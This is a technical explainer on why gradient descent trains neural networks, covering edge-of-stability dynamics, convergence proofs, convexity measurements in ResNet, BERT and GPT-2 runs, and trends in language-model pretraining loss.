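The product vw alternates between above and below 2, landing further away each time, and the loss grows more than a hundredfold. But each step also multiplies v² − w² by 1 − (0.25(vw − 2))², so large errors bring the two weights closer in size, which leads to a flatter minimum. Once the sharpness falls below 20, the oscillations die out and the run converges. Gradient flow keeps v² − w² constant, so it would have stayed at the sharp minimum.

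Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, showed that something similar happens in general. Let u be the sharpest direction and S the sharpness. At a distance x along u from the centre of the swings, the gradient is approximately

∇F + xS u + ½x² ∇S

The middle term changes sign with x and produces the swings. The last term comes from the third derivatives of the loss. It depends on x², so it has the same sign on both sides of the valley and pushes the weights towards lower sharpness at every step. Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. If a = −∇F·∇S measures how strongly ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and b = ‖∇S‖², then

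xₜ₊₁ = −(1 + ηyₜ) xₜ

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η(a − b xₜ²/2)

These two equations produce a cycle.

1. While the swings are small, the sharpness rises by about ηa per step.
2. When it passes 2/η, y becomes positive and the swings grow exponentially.
3. When x² exceeds 2a/b, the push towards flatter weights outweighs progressive sharpening, and the sharpness starts to fall.
4. The sharpness drops below 2/η while the swings are still large. They now shrink, and once they are small the sharpness starts to rise again.

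Apart from the alternating sign of x, this is the classic predator-prey model. The sharpness corresponds to the prey and the magnitude of x to the predators. High sharpness makes x grow in magnitude until it reduces the sharpness. The system has one equilibrium, where x² = 2a/b and the sharpness is 2/η.

Damian and colleagues also explain why the loss keeps falling. Gradient descent swings around a path that follows the gradient while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. The loss along this path falls steadily, and a swing of size x adds about x²/η to it. Because the swings stay bounded, the steady fall outweighs this addition over a long stretch.

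They prove that this description is accurate, with small errors, for on the order of 1/(η√a) steps. The proof assumes that progressive sharpening continues, that only one eigenvalue is near 2/η, and that the higher derivatives behave well. It covers a stretch of training and doesn't show that the run converges. In their experiments, the predictions closely tracked a three-layer fully connected network and a three-layer convolutional one on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a two-layer transformer on movie reviews. Logistic loss often needed a more complicated version of the equations.

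### The path with the swings averaged out

In most runs several eigenvalues reach 2/η one after another, and the swings along their directions interact chaotically. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoid following each swing and predict only the average path. Averaging the gradient formula above removes the middle term, because x averages to zero, but leaves the term in x². With one eigenvalue at the threshold, the averaged weights follow

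dw/dt = −η [∇F + ½q ∇S]

where q is the average of x² and one unit of t is one step. To find q, they use the observation that the sharpness stays at 2/η. Only one value keeps it constant:

q = −2 ∇F·∇S / ‖∇S‖²

This value of q is 2a/b, the resting point of the cycle. Substituting it into the equation removes exactly the part of the gradient that would change the sharpness. When several eigenvalues are at the threshold, a matrix replaces q, and three conditions determine it: no eigenvalue may exceed 2/η, the swings use only directions whose eigenvalue equals 2/η, and their variance can't be negative. When every eigenvalue is below 2/η, the matrix is zero and the equation becomes ordinary gradient flow.

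The main test was a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01. One eigenvalue reached 200 at about step 2,900 and another at about step 3,600. The real weights stayed close to the predicted path but kept moving away from gradient flow. The equation also predicted the variance of the swings along three directions at once, as well as the smoothed loss curve, which is the loss on the averaged path plus 1/η times the total variance of the swings. The predictions were also accurate on several other architectures.

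The method's derivation is informal, and its accuracy falls as the step size grows. Sudden large jumps in the loss can make the prediction less accurate, as can small errors in the predicted variance that build up over a long run. Both problems are more common with cross-entropy than with squared loss.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues prove that the loss along the averaged path never rises. For the same η, it falls no faster than it would under gradient flow from the same weights, because the averaged path can't use the part of the gradient that raises the sharpness. A larger η therefore moves the weights faster but confines the run to flatter weights. These results don't rule out a poor stationary point.

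The average can also hide differences between training examples. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, trained a network to tell cars from trucks on 10,000 images. When the sharpness first reached 2/η, they split the run into one branch that kept the step size and one that halved it. The branch that stayed at the edge fitted atypical and mislabelled images faster, and typical and ambiguous images more slowly. With cross-entropy, it fitted only the mislabelled images faster. The effect weakened as the number of classes grew.

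### Convergence proofs for large steps

Proofs that gradient descent converges from above the threshold exist mainly for very small models. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function on which gradient descent ends with sharpness just below 2/η, as it does on real networks. On plain matrix factorisation, the sharpness usually ends much further below the threshold, as in the two-weight run above, which stopped at 16.4 with a threshold of 20.

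Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, explains the difference for losses of the form l(vw), where l is any sufficiently smooth function of the product of two weights. With a small step size, the product z = vw follows gradient descent on l with the step size η(v² + w²). If that step size is slightly too large, z can settle into jumping between two points on either side of the minimum. Such a two-point cycle exists and attracts nearby runs if

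3(l‴)² − l″ l⁗ > 0

at the minimum, where the primes count derivatives. Gan calls this condition product-stability. While z jumps, v² + w² slowly shrinks, so the step size for z shrinks too. The two points move together until they meet at the minimum.

Gan proves that gradient descent then converges, for any small enough η, from starts near a minimum whose sharpness is slightly above 2/η. If the starting sharpness exceeds the threshold by a sufficient margin, the final sharpness is below 2/η by about

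3(l″)⁴ η / (3(l‴)² − l″ l⁗)

For l(z) = (z² − 1)², which gives the function that Zhu and colleagues study, the final sharpness is 8η below 2/η. If η = 0.01 is small enough for the theorem to apply, the sharpness ends at 200 − 0.08 = 199.92.

Binary cross-entropy satisfies the condition everywhere, because the left-hand side equals p²(1 − p)²(2 − 6p + 6p²), where p is the predicted probability, and this is always positive. The labels must be soft, such as 90% car, because hard labels put the minimum at infinity. The losses (zⁿ − a)² with positive a, which correspond to deeper networks with tied weights, also qualify when n is 2 or more. Plain squared loss doesn't qualify, since its third and fourth derivatives are zero, but other proofs cover it for step sizes up to 4 divided by the sharpness.

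The theorem covers two weights and assumes training starts close to a minimum, so it doesn't explain how a network reaches the edge of stability. Gan also computed a many-weight version of the condition for a tanh network with two hidden layers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The value was strongly positive when the sharpness hovered around the thresholds of 40 and 100. This is encouraging, but no theorem yet connects the measurement to convergence.

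Logistic regression is the other well-understood case. It is a classifier without hidden layers, so its loss is convex. In *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) assume that a flat boundary can separate the two classes perfectly. They prove that with a large constant step size, the loss oscillates for a finite number of steps and then falls at every step.

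A calculation with a single example shows why large steps reduce the loss faster. Suppose the loss is ln(1 + e^(−w)) and the step size is η. Once w is large, each step adds about ηe^(−w) to it, so after t steps w is about ln(ηt) and the loss is about 1/(ηt). A step size ten times larger therefore gives about a tenth of the loss after the same number of steps. The curvature is also about 1/(ηt), which eventually falls far below the stability threshold of 2/η, so even a very large step becomes stable. With several examples, a large step can fit some of them and misclassify others, which causes the early rises in the loss.

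Wu and colleagues extend the theorem to other classification losses that meet certain conditions. Gan cites a similar two-phase result for two-layer nonlinear networks with logistic loss. In these problems training eventually leaves the edge of stability, whereas in Cohen and colleagues' runs with squared loss it stayed there until the end.

### Mini-batches

With mini-batch SGD, the sharpness of the training loss generally settles below 2/η, and further below for smaller batches. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that a different quantity, batch sharpness, settles at 2/η. Batch sharpness is the curvature of a mini-batch's loss in the direction of that mini-batch's gradient, averaged over mini-batches. On a quadratic approximation, a step lowers the loss on its own mini-batch exactly when the curvature for that mini-batch is below 2/η. SGD therefore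 seems to train where a typical step is about as likely to raise the loss on its own mini-batch as to lower it.

Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, derive how far the ordinary sharpness falls short. The stationary variance of SGD along a direction of curvature h, ησ²/(h(2 − ηh)), becomes infinite as h approaches 2/η. Self-stabilisation, however, holds the variance along the sharpest direction at about 2a/b. The two agree only if the sharpness is below 2/η by about

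ηbσ²/(4a)

where σ² is the variance of the gradient noise along that direction. Suppose that η = 0.01, σ² = 0.2 and the swings have variance 2a/b = 0.0001. The gap is then about 10, so the sharpness settles near 190 instead of 200. Halving the mini-batch doubles σ² and roughly doubles the gap. With the full batch, σ² is zero and the gap disappears.

Liao and colleagues prove that SGD follows the equations behind this formula, but only for a limited stretch of training, when the noise is small enough and one eigenvalue is near the threshold. They report that the predicted gaps match measurements on fully connected networks, convolutional networks and ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. The result describes where SGD trains but, like the full-batch theory, it doesn't show that SGD reaches a low loss.

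### Momentum, sign descent and Muon

Momentum of 0.9, a common setting, raises the sharpness limit for stable full-batch gradient descent from 2/η to 3.8/η, and Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness rose to that limit and stayed there. Momentum of 0.9 also makes each gradient's total contribution over the following steps ten times as large. Plain descent needs a step size of 10η to match that overall speed, which lowers its limit to 0.2/η. The limit with momentum is 19 times higher.

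Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, compared ten optimisers with different forms of momentum on CIFAR-10, using mini-batches of 4,096 images, 200,000 steps per run and step sizes from 10⁻⁷ to nearly 1. After rescaling each step size to the overall speed, they found that the optimisers gave almost the same sharpness and loss until close to the edge of stability, where the form of momentum began to matter. At the smallest step sizes, the sharpness fell below its initial value and stayed there, so progressive sharpening doesn't always happen within a run.

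Other methods measure distance differently, such as sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, and spectral descent, on which Muon is based. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues, 2026) defines a generalised sharpness for such methods as the largest curvature over all directions of length 1, with length measured in the method's own way. In full-batch tests on image networks and small transformers, this quantity rose to about 2/η and stayed near or slightly above it. In a test of sign descent on the full CIFAR-10 training set, ordinary sharpness stayed well below 2/η. Computing the generalised sharpness exactly is NP-hard for sign descent, so the measured values are estimates that may be too low.

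### Why the threshold is 2/η

Part of the answer is an exact identity. Let r be a weighted average of the curvature along the line from one set of weights to the next. A step of gradient descent then changes the loss by

−η (1 − ηr/2) ‖∇F‖²

The loss falls if and only if r is below 2/η. Islamov and colleagues conclude that, almost by definition, r must hover around 2/η whenever the loss goes up and down while the gradient stays away from zero.

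Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, goes further and argues that the same identity forces gradient descent to the threshold from any start. Adding it up over a whole run gives

average of r = 2/η − 2 × (total fall in the loss) / (sum of the squared step lengths)

where longer steps count for more in the average. The loss can fall only by a finite amount, so if the sum of squared steps grows without limit, the average tends to 2/η. In Litman's tests on a three-layer network, over 4,000 steps at four step sizes, it did.

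The average curvature is guaranteed to approach 2/η only if the sum of the squared steps grows without limit. A run on F = ½w² with η = 0.1, starting at w = 1, doesn't meet this condition. Its squared steps add up to only 0.053 while the loss falls by 0.5, so the formula gives an average of 20 − 19 = 1, which is the curvature of F, rather than 2/η = 20. The sum grows without limit only if the run keeps making large moves, as it does when it swings across a valley. The identity therefore explains why persistent swings go with a curvature of 2/η, but not why a network's run starts to swing.

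Self-stabilisation explains how an unstable run returns to the threshold, which the identity does not. But it assumes progressive sharpening, and no general theory explains why ordinary networks sharpen. Lee and Lee's experiments suggest that the sharpening comes from the network and the data, since sharpness rose in the same way under every optimiser they tried until it neared the edge of stability.

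## What training runs of ResNet, BERT and GPT-2 show

Most of the theorems so far show where training ends under assumptions about the loss. Sometimes measuring the training loss is enough to show that it is close to its global minimum. Cross-entropy and squared loss are never negative, so a training loss of 0.001 is within 0.001 of the global minimum, whatever the rest of the loss looks like.

### Fitting random labels

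Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label from the ten classes and trained standard networks without changing the step-size schedule. A version of the Inception image classifier with about 1.6 million weights and a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons both reached 100% training accuracy, but did no better than guessing on new images.

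Random labels slowed training only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images of pure noise, and did so faster than real photographs with random labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues suggested that noise images are easier to separate because they lie further apart than photographs of the same kind of object. This agrees with the theorems for very wide networks, where the guaranteed speed depends on the smallest distance between two inputs. But the Inception network had only about 33 weights per image, which makes it far smaller than any network those theorems cover.

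The result was weaker on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. With random labels, a larger Inception network reached about 95% training accuracy. A misclassified image has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2, or 0.69, so the average loss was at least 0.03.

### Does training behave as if the loss were convex?

One possible explanation for these successes is that the loss looks convex along the path that training takes, even if it isn't convex elsewhere. To see what this would give, let w* be any fixed setting of the weights and g the mini-batch gradient. One SGD step changes the squared distance to w* as follows:

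‖wₜ₊₁ − w*‖² = ‖wₜ − w*‖² − 2η g·(wₜ − w*) + η²‖g‖²

If we add this up over T steps, with η proportional to 1/√T and gradients of bounded size, the sum of ∇F(wₜ)·(wₜ − w*) grows no faster than √T on average. This holds for any loss. Only if the loss is convex can we also say that each term of the sum is at least F(wₜ) − F(w*), so that the average gap to the loss at w* shrinks like 1/√T.

Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, measured whether that last step is valid in real runs. Their convexity ratio is

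(sum of ∇F(wₜ)·(wₜ − w*)) / (sum of F(wₜ) − F(w*))

where w* is the end point of a previous training run. A convex loss gives a ratio of at least 1. If the ratio is some K between 0 and 1, the proof still works, but the bound is 1/K times larger. If the ratio is negative, the proof fails.

For the double well used earlier, (w² − 1)² + 0.3w, the ratio at w = 0.5 is −1.8 when w* is the global minimum at −1.04. The slope at w = 0.5 is −1.2, so descent moves right, towards the poor minimum and away from w*.

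Tran and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet. They also pre-trained the language models BERT, which fills in missing words, and GPT-2, which predicts the next word. They ran each task with both SGD with momentum and AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately, and searched for the best step sizes between 10⁻⁶ and 0.1.

| Task | Ratio with AdamW | Ratio with SGD and momentum |
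|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | above 1 | above 0.5 |
| BERT | between 0.1 and 1 | between 0.1 and 1 |
| GPT-2 | negative | negative |

ResNet-18 on ImageNet showed a lack of convexity similar to GPT-2's. The classical argument could therefore explain the CIFAR-10 runs with a bound at most twice as large and the BERT runs with a bound at most ten times as large, but it doesn't explain the ImageNet or GPT-2 runs.

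Training can reach a good minimum even when the ratio is negative, because networks have many equally good minima. In the two-weight network without its ReLU, F = 1.25(vw − 2)², suppose the previous run ended at v = w = 1.41 and the current one is at v = w = −1. Measured against the previous run's end point, the ratio is −9.7. Gradient descent then continues to v = w = −1.41, which also has zero loss, and the ratio at v = w = −1 measured against that end point is 1.7. The GPT-2 result rules out one explanation of why training works, but it isn't evidence that training ends at a high loss.

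In the same runs, Tran and colleagues also tested convexity between consecutive steps, by subtracting the change in a mini-batch's loss predicted from its slope at the new weights from the actual change. On a quadratic loss, the difference is minus half the curvature along the step times the squared step length, so a negative value means that the loss curves upward. The average difference was consistently negative for CIFAR-10 and GPT-2 and positive throughout for ImageNet, while for BERT it kept changing sign. GPT-2's loss therefore curved upward between steps on average, even though the gradients, summed over the run, didn't point back towards the earlier solution. ResNet-18 with the same optimiser settings gave opposite results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so the data matter as well as the architecture.

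### The star-convex path

An earlier and more optimistic claim comes from Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *SGD Converges to Global Minimum in Deep Learning via Star-convex Path*. A loss ℓ is star-convex at w, relative to a minimum w*, if

∇ℓ(w)·(w − w*) ≥ ℓ(w) − ℓ(w*)

This condition is convexity measured only along the line to w*. Zhou and colleagues require it only at the points SGD visits, and only for the loss of the example SGD has just drawn. Their weaker version requires it only in total over each pass through the data. They also assume that some w* fits every example perfectly, so ℓ(w*) = 0.

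The consequence follows from the identity for the squared distance. Star-convexity makes the middle term at most −2ηℓ(wₜ). For a β-smooth loss that is never negative, ‖∇ℓ‖² is at most 2βℓ, so

‖wₜ₊₁ − w*‖² ≤ ‖wₜ − w*‖² − 2η(1 − ηβ) ℓ(wₜ)

If η is below 1/β, each step brings the weights closer to w* unless the example already has zero loss. This holds for any order of examples because it doesn't require averaging over random draws. Zhou and colleagues prove that SGD with a constant step size converges to a global minimum if the condition holds at every step and for every minimum of the drawn example's loss.

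To test the condition, they trained a fully connected network and variants of AlexNet and Inception on CIFAR-10 and MNIST's handwritten digits. They used plain SGD, without momentum, weight decay or batch normalisation, until the training loss was close to zero. The condition held in every pass over the data on MNIST, and after the first several passes on CIFAR-10. In all three CIFAR-10 runs, the distance to the final weights fell with each pass, although the loss fluctuated.

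The choice of w* weakens this evidence, because w* is the end point of the same run. The final weights equal the current ones minus η times the sum of the current and all later gradients. The inner product of the current gradient and the displacement from the end point therefore contains the term η‖g‖², which is always positive and biases the test towards finding star-convexity. The falling distance to w* is even weaker evidence, because a random walk with no loss to minimise would show it too. In a space with millions of dimensions, random steps are nearly perpendicular, so the walk's distance from its own end point is about the step length times the square root of the number of remaining steps.

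Tran and colleagues avoid this bias by taking w* from another run. Their CIFAR-10 ratios are positive throughout, which gives the star-convex picture some independent support. That support doesn't extend to language models, because GPT-2's ratio is negative. The theorem also assumes that some setting of the weights fits all the training text, and none would for a model of GPT-2's size.

### Steps that seem to point uphill

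The other standard way to guarantee convergence relies on smoothness. Tran and colleagues estimated it by computing the same mini-batch's gradient before and after a step and dividing the change by the length of the step. With tuned step-size schedules, the estimates were bounded but often between 1,000 and a million. They rose when the schedule lowered the step size, as the edge of stability would suggest. With constant step sizes, the estimates in most runs fell rapidly at the start, then climbed to a plateau. On two small networks, the estimate closely tracked the sharpness, which takes much more computation to measure in a large model.

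Tran and colleagues tested more directly whether training steps go downhill. The descent inequality assumes that each step points roughly opposite to the gradient. After each step, they computed the gradient on a fresh mini-batch, because a step always points against the gradient of the batch that produced it. They then took the dot product of this gradient and the step, which they called the update correlation. On average it was negative on simple convex problems, as the theory predicts, but positive on almost every deep-learning task. GPT-2 was an exception when trained on a text collection called the Pile, but its average became positive when they shuffled the data or switched to another collection.

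A positive value means that the loss slopes upward in the direction of the step where the step ends, but the step can still have lowered the loss. On F = ½hw² with h = 15 and η = 0.1, gradient descent moves from w = 1 to w = −0.5, overshooting the minimum. The step is −1.5, the new gradient is −7.5, and their product is +11.25, but the loss has fallen from 7.5 to 1.9. On a quadratic, this happens whenever the curvature is between 1/η and 2/η. Tran and colleagues similarly suggest that the weights bounce between the walls of a narrow ravine while making progress along it.

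The textbook argument can't see this progress, because it bounds the loss after a step using only the slope and the largest possible curvature. Tran and colleagues tested an alternative that needs no bound on the curvature. It multiplies each update Δ by a random number s, drawn from the exponential distribution with mean 1. Integration by parts then gives

E[F(w + sΔ) − F(w)] = E[∇F(w + sΔ)·Δ]

With this random scaling, the average change in the loss exactly equals the average slope at the end of the step. In GPT-2 training with the scaling, the running total of these slopes decreased and closely followed the running total of the actual changes in loss. Without the scaling, the total of the update correlations rose while the loss fell.

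### Step sizes in theorems and in practice

The gap also appears in the step sizes. The table compares limits from the earlier theorems with values from actual runs. Du and colleagues' limit applies to a sum over all examples, so the table shows the equivalent limit for an average.

| Condition | Step size allowed | Step size used |
|---|---|---|
| Ghadimi and Lan's best choice for 117,000 steps, if β = 10 and σ = 1 | 0.002 | 0.1 at the peak (ResNet-18) |
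| Du and colleagues, two wide layers, 50,000 examples | about 0.00001 or less, apart from a constant | 0.1 at the peak (ResNet-18) |
| Stable throughout the run, VGG with batch normalisation | 0.0009 | 0.16 |
| Wang, general bound for a chain of 18 weights | 10⁻⁸⁸ | 0.1 at the peak (ResNet-18) |

The third row is the most direct comparison, because both numbers are for the same network and the limit comes from its measured curvature. The first row depends on assumed constants, and the other rows give worst-case limits for models that differ from ResNet-18. Momentum makes the effective step size of the ResNet-18 run another ten times larger.

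Using a β measured during a real run wouldn't close the gap between the theory and real training, because the edge-of-stability experiments showed that sharpness rises when the step size falls.

### A steady loss with moving weights

Many convergence theorems guarantee a small gradient, but real runs often don't reach one. *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines a 101-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet and the language model Transformer-XL trained on Wikipedia text. The training loss levelled off while the gradient stayed away from zero and the weights kept moving.

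The noisy quadratic from earlier behaves in the same way. With h = σ² = 1 and η = 0.1, each weight fluctuates at a typical distance of 0.23 from its minimum, and its gradient has the same typical size. With 1,000 independent weights, the gradient has a length of about 7.3 at almost every step, while the average loss stays constant. However long the run lasts, it would not meet the convergence criterion of a theorem about the gradient.

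Zhang, Li and colleagues therefore study the probability distribution of the weights instead of the weights themselves. They prove that this distribution approaches one that another training step barely changes, which is enough for the average loss to settle. The theorem explains why the loss stops falling, but doesn't predict the value at which it settles.

Tran and colleagues describe another way to relax the definition of a stationary point, due to the mathematician Allen Goldstein. A point w qualifies if some set of nearby points averages to w and the gradients at those points average to nearly zero. In the noisy quadratic, a weight that jumps between −0.23 and 0.23 never has a small gradient, but the two gradients average to zero, so the midpoint of the two positions qualifies. The definition also suits ReLU networks, whose gradient can jump at a kink without ever being small.

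### How much depends on the random start

In the study mentioned earlier, with 50 runs at each of many training-set sizes, every run ended with zero training error. In settings like this, the random seed hardly affects whether training fits the data, but it has a larger effect on accuracy on new data. Picard (2021), in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds and found test accuracies from about 89% to 91%. The seed also determines the order of the examples, so this spread isn't due to the starting weights alone.

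*Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* found that in five training runs of language models, the overall loss fell smoothly, but the loss on individual words often jumped up or down. Many of these jumps were consistent from run to run. Simon and colleagues review evidence that networks trained from different random starts develop similar internal representations, and that the similarity increases with network size and performance. They add that the result depends heavily on how one measures similarity.

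The scale of the starting weights matters much more than the random seed, as seen in the 30-layer network that stalled under Xavier scaling and in the student networks of Chizat and colleagues. The evidence that most seeds work therefore comes from initialisation schemes that practitioners had already chosen because they work.

### How far do language models end from the lowest loss?

For language models, a low loss no longer shows by itself that training has come close to the lowest possible loss. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the usual measure, log-perplexity, is the cross-entropy averaged over every word or piece of a word in a text. If a model gives the word "chocolate" a probability of 25%, that word contributes 1.39.

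The lowest possible value isn't zero, because text is partly unpredictable. If two next words are equally likely, no model can average less than 0.69 there. The final loss on new text has three parts:

final loss = unpredictability of the text + what the best weights would still miss + what the final weights miss beyond that

Only the last part concerns whether training found a global minimum, and experiments measure only the total. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) report in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that OpenAI lists an "unknown floor" among the challenges of its loss measurements.

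Extrapolating a loss curve doesn't reliably give its floor, the value the loss approaches as computation grows. For example, two invented curves, 1 + C^(−0.2) and 0.8 + 1.2 × C^(−0.151), where C is the amount of computation, differ by less than 0.02 for C between 1 and 100, but their floors are 1 and 0.8.

| Computation C | Loss, first curve | Loss, second curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
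| 10 | 1.63 | 1.65 |
| 100 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.06 | 0.95 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Over the first hundredfold increase they differ by about 1% at most, which noise could easily hide, but their floors differ by 0.2.

Comparing optimisers isolates the third part. Two runs with the same architecture, text and amount of computation have the same first two parts, so any difference in loss comes from the training method. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten optimisers on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights, tuning each one separately. Matrix-based methods such as Muon reached a given loss 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models and 1.1 times as fast on the largest. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, reported a larger advantage, with Muon needing about half as much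 computation as AdamW.

The AdamW runs in these comparisons end above the lowest loss their networks could reach, because another optimiser reaches a lower loss with the same resources. The known difference may be small. On the first curve at C = 100, 10% more computation would lower the loss by 0.008, and doubling the computation would lower it by 0.05. Nobody knows how far above the minimum the Muon runs end, so these experiments give a lower bound on AdamW's distance from the minimum but no upper bound for either optimiser.

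Comparisons between successive commercial models are harder to interpret. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. The geometric mean probability given to the correct next token therefore rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

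These measurements can't show whether the newer runs get closer to a global minimum. The architecture, model size and training text may all have changed along with the optimiser, so the second part of the loss may have fallen instead of the third. Raschka notes that the chart plots loss against date and would like to see loss plotted against computation. He also mentions the share of code in the training text as a source of improvement, which matters because the test sample consists of code.

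Some of the curve's shape may also come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss, and that the large fall began with GPT-5.3. It says the figures may not correct for a change in how the models split text into tokens. It also reports that OpenAI acknowledges it has little held-out data, though the article doubts that the acceleration is an artefact. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) published Anthropic's curve in December, and its loss also falls over time.

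In a forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) proposes a mundane explanation for the acceleration: after failing for two years to scale up pre-training, OpenAI fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used much more computation. If this is right, part of the fall reflects better optimisation, since runs with training problems presumably ended further above their minimum. But the published data do not separate that part from the effect of larger models.

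A controlled test by Patel and Han (2026), *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, suggests that data account for much of the progress in pre-training. They trained small models on combinations of public text collections and model recipes from each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The recipes included architecture, initialisation and step-size schedules as well as the optimiser, so the optimiser alone contributed less than the recipes as a whole. They compared scores on ten simple benchmarks because losses aren't comparable between models trained on different texts. They caution that larger models may gain less from careful data selection, and that much of the value of better recipes lay in making large runs possible.

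### Prediction or guarantees?

Simon and colleagues argue that theory should aim at a mechanics of training, like the physics of motion and heat. Researchers know a network's update rule exactly and can record every weight and gradient, so training is hard to predict because of its complexity rather than any hidden causes. The theory would predict overall quantities, such as the loss or the sharpness, and would be allowed to fail in small or handcrafted cases. It would therefore not have to cover the contrived datasets in the hardness proofs or the chain of saddles that delays gradient descent exponentially.

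Simon and colleagues' strongest practical example is the choice of step size under μP, a scaling scheme that keeps features changing at large width. For transformers trained on Wikipedia text, the best step size falls as the network gets wider under ordinary scaling but hardly changes under μP, so engineers can tune it on a small model and reuse it on a large one. None of the convergence theorems offers anything as useful. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation holds only in the limit of infinite width and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at realistic widths. They also list as open questions why Adam and Muon consistently beat SGD on language models, and what determines how fast the loss falls with model size, data and computation.

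The second gap matters for anyone who relies on extrapolation. Cotra and Denain note that standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown in 2026, but OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times faster that year. A law fitted to past runs can fail when the training recipe changes, and it can't reveal a failure that none of those runs encountered. The proofs about dead neurons did reveal such a failure, by identifying a cause and calculating how its probability depends on width.

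A proof can also be useful to engineers if it describes the method they use. Muon replaces each update matrix with one that moves the weights equally far in every direction, but in practice it only approximates that matrix. Shulgin analysed the approximate version and concluded that a less precise approximation calls for a smaller step size, so the two should be tuned together. Experiments on NanoGPT confirmed this conclusion.

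Tran and colleagues found that none of the assumptions they tested reliably describes real training, which limits the relevance of guarantees that depend on them. They recommend developing new assumptions and checking them by measuring, in training runs of realistic size, the quantities that the proofs use. For example, a proof about language-model training needs an assumption that GPT-2 satisfies.
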